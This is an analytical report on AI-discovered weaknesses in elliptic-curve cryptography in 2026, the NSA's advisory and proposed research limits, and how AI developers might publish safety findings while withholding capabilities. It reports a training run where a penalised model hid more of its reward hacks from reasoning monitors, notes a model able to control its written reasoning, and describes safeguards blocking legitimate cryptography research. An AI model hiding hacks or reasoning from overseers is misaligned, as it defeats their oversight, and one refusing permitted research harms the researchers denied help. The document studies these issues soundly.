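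On 7 December, news outlets carried a Reuters report that the NSA was considering wider restrictions. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026) attributes this to two people familiar with the matter. According to Constantin's *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (2026), the Reuters report also stated that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused work. Grubbs writes that the *New York Times* identified elliptic-curve cryptography as an area of concern on the same day.

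On 8 December, the NSA responded to the reports of a pause. *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) describes the agency as pushing back. According to Grubbs, the NSA said that it was working with the laboratories to protect their research and staff from foreign spies, and denied that it wanted to slow technological progress. This denial does not quite contradict the earlier reports, because the agency could have asked for a pause in cryptanalysis alone without trying to slow progress in general. The request probably took place, since several news organisations reported it, but what each laboratory stopped doing, and for how long, is much less certain.

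### What the laboratories and agencies released

The July and December disclosures differ most in the information they contain about the attacks. The table breaks them down into the same five categories used for the DES design.

| What the owner can release | July: HAWK and seven-round AES | December: cryptography in use |
|---|---|---|
| The hardened product | None, though longer keys would repair HAWK | The post-quantum standards, which NIST had issued in 2024 |
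| The rules it satisfies | None | Already public, since NIST developed the standards openly |
| The reasons for the rules | The complete attacks | Withheld |
| The fact that an attack exists | Released | Released on 2 December |
| The strength of the attack | Exact figures | No figures, only an assurance about "immediate and widespread" threats |

In the 1970s IBM released a hardened cipher and tried to hide that an attack existed. In December, by contrast, the laboratories and the NSA announced that an attack existed. They could point to a defence that NIST had already developed against a different threat, quantum computers. The post-quantum standards rest on different mathematics from RSA and elliptic curves, so nobody can study them to work out what the AI models found.

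The general advice to adopt these standards also revealed little, because governments and companies were already planning the change and only the urgency was new. Sabin notes that in March Google had moved its recommended deadline forward to 2029.

Anthropic probably made its discovery between the end of July and the beginning of December. In its July article, it described the attacks on HAWK and AES as the strongest it had found so far. It would hardly have written this if it already knew of a serious weakness in widely used cryptography. If the talks that VandeHei dates to the summer already concerned this weakness, the discovery came near the start of that period, but the talks may have begun with earlier and more general progress.

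Defenders learned from the announcement that something was wrong, but not what to repair first. Soghoian feared that frightened organisations would rush their upgrades, without the years of planning and testing that went into preparing computers to handle dates from the year 2000. A hurried upgrade can take important systems out of service. More detail would have helped organisations set priorities, but it would also have helped attackers.

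### Working out the weak method from the advice

The NSA did release one kind of detail, in a technical advisory published with its press release. For organisations that can't adopt post-quantum methods immediately, the advisory also covers what to look for in existing systems and what to use in the meantime. Outsiders began to draw conclusions from it within hours.

Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, published the most detailed reading on 2 December. The NSA had told operators to check in particular for methods missing from its approved lists, and gave examples. These included elliptic curves other than P-384 and the still larger P-521, as well as a signature method that normally uses another 256-bit curve, Curve25519. The reasoning goes by elimination:

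1. The NSA wants everyone to move to the post-quantum standards, so it presumably considers them sound.
2. It accepts RSA with 3,072-bit keys as a temporary measure, so the discovery probably does not break RSA.
3. It also accepts P-384, so the discovery probably does not break large elliptic curves.
4. Of the widely used methods, this leaves the 256-bit curves, P-256 and Curve25519, which protect a large part of web traffic.

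Valsorda concluded that these curves were "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". He also inferred that the attack runs on ordinary computers, because a new method for quantum computers would be an urgent threat only if someone had also made great progress in building one, and the agencies mentioned no such progress. He took the phrase "immediate and widespread" to mean that the attack might be barely practical and too expensive for most organisations.

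Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, read the same advisory that day and was less convinced. Earlier NSA guidance had already specified P-384 and RSA with at least 3,072 bits, so he would have expected both in this advisory even if nobody had found a new attack. He thought the urgency could simply reflect AI's improvement at mathematics and the government's experience of how slowly it replaces its own systems. Two days later Garrett (2026), in *What do we do with keys?*, wrote that the NSA typically recommends only one algorithm of each broad type, so leaving one off the list does not mean that it is insecure.

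Steven Bellovin of Columbia University largely accepted Valsorda's reading on 3 December, in SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026). He concluded that an AI system had probably found a method good enough to threaten some elliptic curves. He was more surprised that RSA was still acceptable, which suggested to him that AI had made no progress on factoring large numbers. He also warned that the NSA worries about information that must stay secret for 75 years or more, which most people do not have.

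Hurst's objection explains why P-384 and RSA-3072 appear in the advisory, but not why the advisory treats P-256 and 2,048-bit RSA differently. Neither is on the approved lists, and by the usual estimates 2,048-bit RSA is easier to break, taking about 2^112 steps compared with 2^128 for P-256. Yet the NSA did not include short RSA keys among its examples of what to look for, and a footnote allows them where older equipment requires them. If the NSA had only been repeating its general standards, it would have had at least as much reason to warn about 2,048-bit RSA as about P-256. The difference makes more sense if the NSA had learned something about elliptic curves, although the reason may be that 2,048-bit RSA is harder to remove from old equipment.

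Schneier (2026), in *NSA Urging Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, took the advisory on 3 December to imply a break in elliptic-curve systems. According to Soghoian, he then added that a reliable source had told him P-256 was "broken", but noted that cryptographers use the word differently from most people. They call a method broken if anyone finds an attack faster than the best one its designers allowed for, even if that attack still needs a great deal of computing power. That meaning fits the claim in Axios that the laboratories had not cracked encryption but might do so with enough computing power.

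By 8 December, the public evidence favoured Valsorda's conclusion but did not prove it, since his widely cited article may have influenced the journalists and their sources. If he was right, the advice on temporary measures had revealed which type of cryptography had the weakness and roughly which key sizes were at risk. The NSA could hardly have avoided this. Telling organisations to stop using every older method at once would have left those that could not yet adopt post-quantum cryptography with nothing to use, and approving P-256 as a temporary measure would have left them exposed.

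### Whether the NSA already knew

In a post of 4 December, Wang went further and suggested that the AI models had only rediscovered an attack the NSA had known since 2015 or earlier. This is conjecture, and he introduces it with the words "I suspect". He starts from the NSA's notice and revised list of that year, which dropped P-256 without a convincing explanation, and adds three arguments from the events of 2026:

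- If the attack had surprised the NSA a few weeks earlier, the agency could not have been confident that nobody would soon extend it to P-384. New attacks usually improve.
- The NSA had long opposed hybrid methods, which combine a post-quantum method with an elliptic curve in case one of them fails. It would have had little reason to want the second layer if it knew that the curve was weak.
- Once AI models could reproduce the attack, the NSA could no longer keep it to itself, and the danger to American users outweighed the value of reading other people's messages.

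None of these arguments is strong. Axios reports that the government and the laboratories had been in contact since the summer, so the NSA may have had months to examine how the attack behaves on larger curves. The NSA also recommends P-384 only as a temporary measure. The new advisory includes configuration instructions for organisations that need a hybrid, and a widely available hybrid uses Curve25519. Valsorda takes this as a sign that the NSA had opposed hybrids to keep systems simple, as it said at the time. The third argument explains why an agency with a secret attack might give it up, but an agency that had just heard of the attack would issue the same warning.

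Soghoian points out that only people with access to classified information can say what the NSA knew. He adds that if it had known and kept quiet to exploit the weakness, an earlier warning could have spared everyone a rushed and expensive migration. The same objection applies to the secrecy about differential cryptanalysis, which left the designers of FEAL and other ciphers unprotected. But silence would have harmed many more people this time, since far more depend on P-256 than ever used FEAL.

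### Less time and more work than with DES

IBM and the NSA kept differential cryptanalysis out of the open literature for up to 16 years. Anthropic and OpenAI separately found weaknesses within a few months of each other, so any plan that relies on long secrecy is unrealistic. Their discoveries were less independent than Biham and Shamir's, since the two companies build similar models and train them on much the same published research. But this similarity makes the outlook worse, because any other laboratory with a comparable model is in a similar position. The two companies acknowledge in their statement of 5 December that "American labs are not the only research labs", and Wang guesses that a Chinese model will find the same result within a few months to a year.

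The defence also takes much longer to reach users. A bank that bought a DES chip in 1977 was protected from the first day without doing anything. In 2026 every organisation has to find its own vulnerable systems and replace the cryptography in them. Anthropic and OpenAI, which know what the attack is and have plenty of engineers, plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027. According to Hurst, the British cybersecurity agency still asks organisations with high-value data or critical systems to finish their most important work by the start of 2031.

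Some systems will take longer. Many devices check the signature on a software update with a method built into the hardware, and the NSA warns that owners may have to replace the equipment to change it. Hurst points out that even a determined government moves slowly. In 2008 the White House gave federal agencies until December 2009 to add signatures to their internet address records. Nearly seventeen years after that deadline, NIST still finds federal domains without them.

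Migration cannot protect encrypted traffic that an adversary has already recorded and can decrypt once an attack becomes practical. Signatures do not have this problem, because a forged signature is useful only while someone still accepts it. But a system stays exposed until it stops trusting every old signing key, even if it has added a new one.

Because of these differences, withholding the attack of 2026 helps everyone who has not yet migrated, for as long as nobody else finds it, whereas withholding the DES criteria did nothing for DES users. This is a better reason for secrecy than IBM and the NSA had, but it only applies if people use the time to migrate. The warning of 2 December was therefore necessary, even though other laboratories learned from it that the search was worthwhile. VandeHei reports that the NSA issued it sooner than even the companies had expected, partly because officials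 feared that China might steal the work.

### The dispute over restricting research

The government was also considering limits on who may do this research. According to Grubbs, the Reuters report listed three possible measures: security clearances for sensitive work, limits on how commercial customers can use AI models in cryptanalysis, and privileged NSA access to any discoveries. He records that on 6 December Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, endorsed government authority over such research and its publication. He also records that on 8 December Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, raised the idea of letting only government bodies and national laboratories use some dangerous AI abilities, such as breaking encryption.

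By 8 December, Anthropic had imposed limits of its own. Grubbs quotes the new rules as barring customers from using Claude "to develop novel or improved methods to break widely used cryptography". The company expected the safeguards to affect fewer than 0.006 percent of sessions on its Opus models, but acknowledged that they might also block legitimate work, including the design of new cryptography.

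The case for restrictions is based on two different fears. One is that a foreign government will steal what the laboratories have found. That is a reason to guard the results closely, and perhaps to produce fewer of them until security improves, but not to stop a professor from using a commercial model. The other is that customers will use commercial models to find attacks themselves. Limits on customers do address this danger, at least while no unrestricted model is equally capable.

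The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser opposed slowing the research, and Anthropic and OpenAI cite her in their joint statement, arguing that slowing legitimate work will not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries. Two companies quickly reached the same kind of result, which supports her argument. But it applies more clearly to research inside the laboratories than to what they sell. A company can look for weaknesses itself, warn the people at risk, and still refuse to let every customer run the same search. Anthropic cited Goldwasser on 5 December, and by 8 December it had restricted its customers.

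Grubbs, a cryptographer at the University of Michigan, objects to this arrangement. Engineers responding to the new weaknesses need the best models to understand them, find vulnerable systems and assess replacements. He argues that badly designed safeguards would hinder these engineers when they most need help. He expects large companies to negotiate exceptions while small firms and independent researchers go without. He also expects some academics to move abroad and others to join the laboratories, where their work would in practice be secret. He believes this could give the NSA the control over public cryptography that it has sought at various times for half a century. Geller (2026), in *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions*, reported on 7 December that industry leaders and independent experts thought research controls would harm national security.

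Some of Grubbs's predictions, such as the departure of academics, are speculative, and he wrote them in anger within days of the news. But his point about the effect on his field is stronger than it looks from Anthropic's figure of 0.006 percent of sessions. So few people study how to break ciphers that the safeguards could stop a large part of their work and still affect only a tiny share of all sessions. Grubbs reports that models had begun refusing his colleagues help that they would readily have given a few weeks earlier.

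The restrictions look most questionable when applied to the post-quantum standards. Schneier was at first surprised by the NSA's advice, because these methods are newer than RSA and elliptic curves and cryptographers have studied them less, so one would expect AI to find more weaknesses in them. HAWK had passed two years of expert review before a model halved its effective key length in 60 hours. SIKE, another candidate in NIST's post-quantum process, could be broken in an hour on a laptop. The standards NIST chose have held up much better. Valsorda finds it reassuring that the laboratories have examined them and found nothing worse than the theoretical result of 30 November.

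That reassurance depends on the laboratories continuing to look for weaknesses and reporting what they find. Anthropic's new rules also cover attacks on the post-quantum standards, and apply even to customers who have passed its checks for cybersecurity work, so outside researchers cannot use its models to test the methods everyone is now supposed to adopt. They would have to take the word of a few companies and the NSA that the standards are sound, much as the critics of DES had to in 1976. Letting vetted academics test the standards with the models, provided they first report any weakness privately, would keep most of the benefit of the restrictions and remove much of this objection.

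## Releasing AI safety findings while withholding capabilities

Suppose a company or government is developing advanced AI in secret and wants to publish its safety findings without releasing capability knowledge, meaning knowledge of how to build a more powerful system. IBM and the NSA were in a similar position in 1974, except that they were withholding knowledge of an attack, differential cryptanalysis. For each finding, the developer can ask whether others could use it without knowing the reasons behind it, and whether they could reconstruct capability knowledge from it. The answers depend on the kind of finding.

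| Finding | Can others use it without the reasons? | Does it reveal capability knowledge? |
|---|---|---|
| A warning about a training practice | Yes | Hardly any |
| A safeguard against misuse | Yes, as a finished tool | Little, but a detailed specification can point to other dangerous knowledge |
| A test result | Partly | It shows how strong a model is, but not how to build one |
| An alignment method | Rarely | Often, because the same training makes the model more useful |
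| A risk assessment | Yes, if they trust whoever made it | The conclusion reveals little, but the evidence may reveal a lot |

### A warning about training

Google published a warning of this kind in October 2026, alongside its model Gemini 4 Argon. Current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to check what the model is doing. During training, a model sometimes finds a way to score well without doing the task as intended, which researchers call reward hacking. A developer who sees a model planning this may be tempted to penalise it for what it wrote. Google had done this by accident in one small training run.

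Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, words associated with hacking became 61 percent rarer, but solutions that looked like hacks became 26 percent more common. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. If those solutions are a fair measure of hacking, for every 100 hacks at the start of training there were 126 at the end, and the number the model did not mention rose from about 11 to about 46. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer had access to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant.

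The exact figures come from a single small run that was not part of any production model, so they may not carry over to other models, but the comparison run makes the direction of the effect credible. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the result as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

Other developers can follow the advice without knowing the reasons for it, and it does not reveal to rivals how Google trains its best models. Because the reasons describe a mistake, Google could publish them more freely than IBM could have explained its S-box rules. The reasons also make the advice more convincing, since a developer who counted only the mentions of hacking would think the penalty had worked.

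Unlike Google, a secret project would reveal its model's existence to rivals if it warned about a failure that appears only in models far stronger than the public ones. The project could avoid this by reproducing the failure in a small model and publishing only that experiment. It would have to withhold any failures it could not reproduce this way, and those may be the most important ones.

### Safeguards and the dangers they describe

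Developers also build safeguards to stop people from using a model to do harm, such as filters that block requests for help with weapons. Google's report discusses how completely its safeguards cover cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and how well they withstand users' attempts to defeat them.

Naming such broad categories reveals almost nothing, because everyone knows they are dangerous. For example, the rule Anthropic introduced in December against using Claude to attack widely used cryptography named a subject that the NSA had already made public. But a specification that listed the exact procedures to block would tell readers which ones the developer's experts expect to work. The project would then reveal how to cause harm, even if it revealed nothing about building models.

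Researchers have found a way to avoid this in at least one case. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) is a public set of questions for checking whether a model has dangerous knowledge of biology, chemistry or computer security. The questions cover related knowledge but leave out the most dangerous facts. A developer who has tried to remove dangerous knowledge from a model can use WMDP to check whether the removal worked. The result is less certain than that of a direct test, since a model might lose the related knowledge but keep some of the dangerous facts.

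Releasing a finished safeguard can also be riskier than releasing a finished cipher. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, discuss Grover, a language model that a University of Washington team built to write fake news so that people could learn to detect it. The team first gave the largest version only to researchers who requested it by email, then released it to everyone several months later. The team also built a detector for machine-written articles and found that the articles it missed were harder to catch afterwards, unless the detector was trained on many of them. Shevlane and Dafoe consider this a reason not to make such a detector freely available.

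DES was designed to stay secure even when attackers had its complete tables, but filters and detectors often protect better when the people they are meant to stop don't have a copy. A project can therefore share a filter or detector by giving it to other developers, or running it for them as a service, without publishing it.

### What a test result shows

Developers test their models for dangerous abilities, and governments and the public have good reason to want the results. A rival cannot learn how to build the model from a score, but it can learn that such a model exists and roughly how strong it is. A safety score reveals more about a model's strength when it correlates more closely with general ability.

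Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, measured this for several dozen safety tests and models. For their main results, they took 26 chat models and their scores on 12 ordinary tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. They put all the tests on the same scale and combined them into a single capabilities score:

score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂

Here z₁ to z₁₂ are a model's results on the 12 tests, and w₁ to w₁₂ are fixed weights. The weights come from principal component analysis, a standard method for finding the weighted sum that spreads the models out as widely as possible. This sum accounted for about 71 percent of the variation in the results.

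Ren and colleagues then calculated the correlation between the models' ranking by capabilities score and their ranking on each safety test. A correlation of 100 percent means the rankings are identical, 0 means they are unrelated, and −100 percent means one is the reverse of the other. A higher safety score always means a safer model. For comparison, the average correlation between the ordinary tests was 67.5 percent. They call anything under 40 percent low.

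| What the test measures | Test | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding long texts, used in research on supervising stronger models | QuALITY | 88.8% |
| Knowledge of everyday ethics | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Giving answers that people are likely to prefer | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| Treating people of different groups alike in decisions | Discrim-Eval | 33.2% |
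| Resisting people's written attempts to get round a model's refusals | Human Jailbreaks | −31.4% |
| Not repeating the user's opinion back | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
| Lacking dangerous knowledge of biology | WMDP | −87.5% |

"Safetywashing: Do AI Safety Benchmarks Actually Measure Safety Progress?" (2024) concluded that around half of the safety tests it examined largely measure general capability or the computing power spent on training. A developer could therefore make a model more powerful and advertise the higher scores as progress on safety, a practice the paper calls safetywashing.

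If a project wants to hide how capable its model is, a safety score with a strong negative correlation with general capability is as revealing as one with a strong positive correlation. If the project published only its model's WMDP biology score, rivals could estimate fairly well how the model ranks against others in general capability. They could infer much less from a jailbreak resistance result. However, these figures come from models of 2024 or earlier, and the link would be weaker for a model whose developer had deliberately removed dangerous knowledge.

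The way researchers define a safety property can also determine how much it overlaps with capability. A model is well calibrated if it is right 70 percent of the time when it claims to be 70 percent confident. A common measure of this is the Brier score, where lower is better. For a model that always states the same confidence, it is

(accuracy − confidence)² + accuracy × (1 − accuracy).

The Brier score is the sum of two terms, and lower scores are better. The first term, the squared gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, is the only one that measures calibration. The second is the model's accuracy multiplied by its error rate. A model with 60 percent confidence that is right 60 percent of the time scores 0 + 0.24 = 0.24. A model with 95 percent confidence that is right 90 percent of the time scores 0.0025 + 0.09 = 0.0925, which is much better, although the first model is perfectly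 calibrated and the second is not. Across the chat models, the Brier score had a 95.5 percent correlation with accuracy, while a measure based on the first term alone had a 20.1 percent correlation. A project could therefore publish the calibration-only measure and reveal little about its model's general ability.

Tests are often easier to share than results. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually good at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, which makes the reasoning less reliable as evidence of what the model is doing. Nobody knew this when Google released the model because the test, CoTControl, did not yet exist. A secret project that devised such a test could publish it and keep its own scores private. But developers compete on published tests, so a test whose scores closely track capability may encourage them to build stronger models.

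A developer can also show the scores to an outsider and publish only the outsider's judgement. In September 2026, METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, assessed how well Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 could do AI research (METR, 2026). Anthropic gave METR the model's scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire, an interview with a staff member, and ten working days of access to the model with its reasoning visible. The public got a short summary. METR wrote the first draft, but Anthropic could edit it before METR approved the final text.

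### Alignment methods that improve the product

Alignment researchers try to make models do what people intend. Their best-known product, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), is a safety method that is hard to separate from capability. People compare pairs of a model's answers, and a second model learns to predict which one they will prefer. The first model is then trained to give answers that the second model rates highly.

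Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published an early version of reinforcement learning from human feedback in 2017 as a way to teach AI systems goals that are hard to write down. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of GPT-3, even though GPT-3 was more than a hundred times larger. That November OpenAI released ChatGPT, which it had trained with a similar method.

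Nobody can use RLHF without knowing the procedure, and that same procedure makes the product better. As with public-key cryptography, any published version would include the part a rival would want.

Paul Christiano, lead author on the 2017 paper, defended this research in January 2023 in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He argued that researchers needed simple methods like RLHF before they could work productively on harder alignment problems, and that many of the more ambitious proposals use the same components. He thought the effect on capabilities was small because training models to imitate good answers worked nearly as well, and because companies would have developed RLHF anyway as it became more valuable. He also thought that holding it back might have led people to underestimate their models for a while and then catch up abruptly. He did not claim that all work on RLHF helps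 with safety.

Christiano's claim that RLHF mattered little commercially looks weak, since ChatGPT had become a huge success in the two months before he wrote. His argument that companies would have developed RLHF anyway is stronger, but it also reduces the credit safety researchers deserve for the method's safety benefits, which would soon have arrived without them. His defence therefore depends mainly on how much the early work's head start helped research on harder problems, which is difficult to measure.

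Ren and colleagues' results suggest that the overlap is large. Scores on MT-Bench, which measures how well a model's answers match human preferences, correlate with capability more strongly than ordinary capability tests correlate with one another. The researchers mention a simple explanation, that people prefer smarter assistants, so training a model to please people also trains it to be smarter.

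However, they go too far in concluding that alignment theory is a counterproductive guide for research. A high correlation shows that MT-Bench does not isolate alignment, but alignment may still be a separate property that the benchmark fails to measure. Their own sycophancy result suggests this, because more capable chat models were more likely to repeat the user's opinion, an alignment failure that greater capability made worse. A method that corrected only this failure would be much easier to release than RLHF.

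The overlap between safety and capabilities findings may be growing, because developers now use models for their own research. A model that often ignores instructions or cheats on its tests is a poor research assistant. A method that corrects this makes the model safer and also speeds up any research the developer does with it.

### The evidence Anthropic removed

On 5 November 2026 METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The speed-up matters for safety because models that help build their successors could become dangerous sooner than anyone has prepared for. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had a team at the company from 12 August to 29 October, equivalent to roughly 2.5 full-time staff. The team held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test results, computing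 power, staff numbers and the use of AI.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast. It guessed, with much uncertainty, that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the acceleration.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens by describing what is missing from it. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR could disclose that the company had done so and whether any findings depended heavily on the removed material. METR was free to publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for them. The company described the removals as "aimed at removing confidential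 information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR found some of them hard to describe clearly without revealing what they hid, but it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that the removed material included an analysis of possible bottlenecks. The published case relies mostly on AECI, Anthropic's index of its models' results on many benchmarks. METR estimated that this index had been growing at 1.9 times its earlier rate since October 2025. Other reasonable analyses gave values from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. A reader with only the published evidence could therefore still believe there had been little acceleration. METR warns that much of the removed material had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not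 have settled the question either.

Anthropic's reason for the removals is credible. A rival that reads METR's conclusion learns that using AI for research can pay off, and roughly how much, but not how to do it. The evidence could reveal more, since an analysis of bottlenecks could show the rival where to spend its money. But a reader cannot tell whether some of the removed evidence was merely embarrassing to Anthropic, just as outsiders in 1976 could not tell whether DES contained a hidden strength or a trapdoor. METR's right to disclose the removals makes this less worrying, since METR saw the evidence and had no obvious reason to protect the company.

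An earlier disclosure is harder to defend. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's public risk report of August stated that AI had significantly sped up the company's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two, which it considered more likely to be too high than too low, but added that the true factor might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

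The difference mattered because the company had set an early warning threshold for this kind of acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of 15 July was low, but said it was plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Publishing "roughly two" would have given rivals almost no more information about how to build a model, so protecting capability knowledge does not justify the vaguer wording.

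Mowshowitz supports a proposal for Congress to subpoena the full assessment. The evidence would then reach people who can act on it but would not become public. The Senate committee did something similar with DES in 1978, but it published only four pages, some of them inaccurate. METR's account of the missing evidence is much more useful to outsiders than those four pages.

### Who learns from a release

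The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the general problem in his 2011 paper *Information Hazards*. An information hazard is a risk that comes from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. His types include data hazards, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly virus, idea hazards, where a general idea is dangerous even without the details, and attention hazards, where the danger comes from pointing people to something they could already have known. METR's conclusion about Anthropic is at most an attention hazard, since every large developer already knew that AI might speed up research. The bottleneck analysis would probably be a data hazard.

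Shevlane and Dafoe ask who would benefit from a publication. They consider whether attackers and defenders would have found the information anyway, and whether each has the skill to use it. For defenders, they also consider whether a good defence exists and how hard it would be to spread. They conclude that publication is most helpful to attackers in a "Goldilocks zone", who can apply a finding but could not have discovered it.

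Each part of a release helps different groups. A scientific idea is most useful to highly skilled groups that nearly found it themselves, since weaker groups cannot turn it into a working system. Code helps less skilled groups, and a finished model helps those that could not afford to train one. A secret project could therefore publish an idea that its strongest rivals probably already have, but withhold the code that would let many others use it.

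Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively argue that publishing AI research will increase misuse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. A company can fix its software in weeks and send the fix to every user, but AI misuse often exploits social habits that are harder to change. For example, criminals used artificial speech to imitate the head of a company on the phone, and people cannot simply stop recognising each other by voice.

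That pessimism applies less to findings about how to train a safe model. Only a few developers build the most powerful models, and each can change its own training without asking millions of people to change their habits. If those developers followed Google's advice on written reasoning, it could reach nearly all of the most powerful models. These safety findings are more like software repairs than warnings about faked voices, so publishing them should usually do more good.

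Neither this framework nor the measurements of Ren and colleagues directly answers the secret project's question. Shevlane and Dafoe are mainly concerned with people who misuse AI on purpose, and only briefly extend their argument to people who use it carelessly. Ren and colleagues measured whether safety scores rise with capability, not how much a rival gains by reading about a safety method. The description of a method can reveal how a developer trains its models even if the method improves a score unrelated to capability. To measure that kind of leak, someone would have to give the description to a team that did not know the method and see how much that team's models improved. METR's assessment at least documents a case in which a developer judged the leak serious enough to remove most of the key evidence.

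### Where the comparison with DES breaks down

The comparison between AI safety findings and the DES design criteria is original to this report. Shevlane and Dafoe come close, listing cryptography among the more secretive fields and warning against copying another field's disclosure rules, but they do not discuss DES. Their warning applies here too, because the two cases differ in several ways.

A bank could buy a DES chip and be protected without understanding how it worked. An AI developer usually has to apply a safety method to its own model, which differs from the one the method was designed for. A developer who doesn't know the reasons for the method may change something the method depends on, as the designer of GDES did with DES. Except for simple prohibitions like Google's, most safety methods therefore lose much of their benefit to other developers when a project withholds the reasons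 for them.

The NSA lost intelligence whenever a foreign government adopted a stronger cipher, whereas an AI developer may be safer when a rival adopts a better safety method. If the rival loses control of its AI, the damage may reach everyone, including a developer that withheld a way to prevent it. Even a selfish developer therefore has a reason to share safety findings. This reason is weaker for methods like RLHF, which also improve the rival's product. It may also be weaker if a safety method makes a rival confident enough to release a more dangerous model sooner.

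AI developers also appear to rediscover each other's findings faster than cryptographers did in the 1970s, judging by the nearly simultaneous discoveries at Anthropic and OpenAI. If other developers' models are also improving twice as fast as before, a rival can make up in six months what used to be a year's lead, so secrecy gains the project less time. Publishing a safety finding achieves less too, because other developers would soon have found it themselves, but an early release could still matter if they are about to train a dangerous model.

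The DES tables were also public, so outsiders could eventually measure how well they resisted the attack. Nobody can yet check a model's safety this way, and a method that works on today's models may fail on stronger ones. A secret project with few outside critics is more likely to be wrong about its own methods, as the IBM team was when it overlooked linear cryptanalysis. That mistake did little harm in practice, but a similar one about a very powerful model might do a great deal of harm, so outside criticism is more valuable here than it was for DES.

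### Ways to release a finding

A project does not have to choose between publishing everything and publishing nothing.

| Option | What stays secret | What rivals learn | Who becomes safer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release a finished tool without the reasons | How the tool works, unless outsiders can study it | What the tool can do | Anyone who can use it unchanged |
| Publish after a fixed delay | Everything until the date | Everything after the date | Nobody at first, then all developers who still need the finding |
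| Share privately with other developers | Details that the public and smaller developers would need | Everything, if they are among the recipients | Users of the recipients' models, and anyone those models could harm |
| Publish a conclusion that an outsider has checked | The evidence | The conclusion | People who can act on it without the evidence |

Releasing a finished tool is closest to what IBM did with DES. This works for a filter that other developers can place in front of their models, but not for a training method. Releasing a whole model instead would show rivals how capable it is.

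A fixed delay would avoid the main fault in how IBM and GCHQ handled their secrets. Neither set a date, so they kept quiet long after the original reasons had weakened. The delay should depend on how soon rivals are likely to find the result themselves. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a project has four rivals, and each has a 25 percent chance of finding a certain method within six months. If their chances are independent, the probability that at least one finds it is

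1 − 0.75⁴ ≈ 68 percent.

After six months, the project is probably no longer the only one with the method, but on average three of its four rivals will still be training models without the safety benefit. The case for publication therefore becomes strong well before every rival has rediscovered the method. The rivals' chances of finding it are not independent, because they use similar models and read the same research, so it is more likely than this estimate implies that none or several of them will find it.

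Announcing a delayed publication date for one particular finding can tell rivals that there is something to look for. A standing rule to publish every safety finding after, say, nine months, unless someone can justify an exception, would reveal much less about any one of them. It would also help if people outside the project decided the exceptions, since its own staff can nearly always think of a reason to wait.

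Private sharing gets a finding to other developers sooner. GCHQ shared its invention with allied agencies, and Anthropic gave other companies advance copies of its July attacks. When a method improves both safety and capability, sharing it privately limits how many rivals benefit. The recipients are also the rivals best able to use the capability knowledge, but Shevlane and Dafoe's framework suggests that this does less harm than it seems to, because the strongest developers are the most likely to find the method themselves. Developers just behind them would gain more capability from the method, but if their models are nearly as powerful, they may also need it just as much for safety. Private sharing also leaves out academics, who are the most likely to find a mistake in the method and publish it.

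Whether the public can rely on a reviewed conclusion depends heavily on what the reviewer is allowed to see and publish. METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports under different terms. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR could compare drafts with and without the removed passages. For a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) again saw the complete text and discussed what Anthropic had removed for the public version. But Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied heavily on internal tests, monitoring and a staff survey that were not public, and METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave this evidence out. In September, Anthropic could edit the summary METR wrote of its evaluation of Mythos 5.1.

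The November terms were better for the public than those in February and September, because METR could disclose which of its conclusions depended on removed evidence. METR still could not challenge a removal by publishing the removed passage. A project that wanted outsiders to trust it could let a third party, such as a government office with access to both versions, rule on any removal the reviewer disputed.
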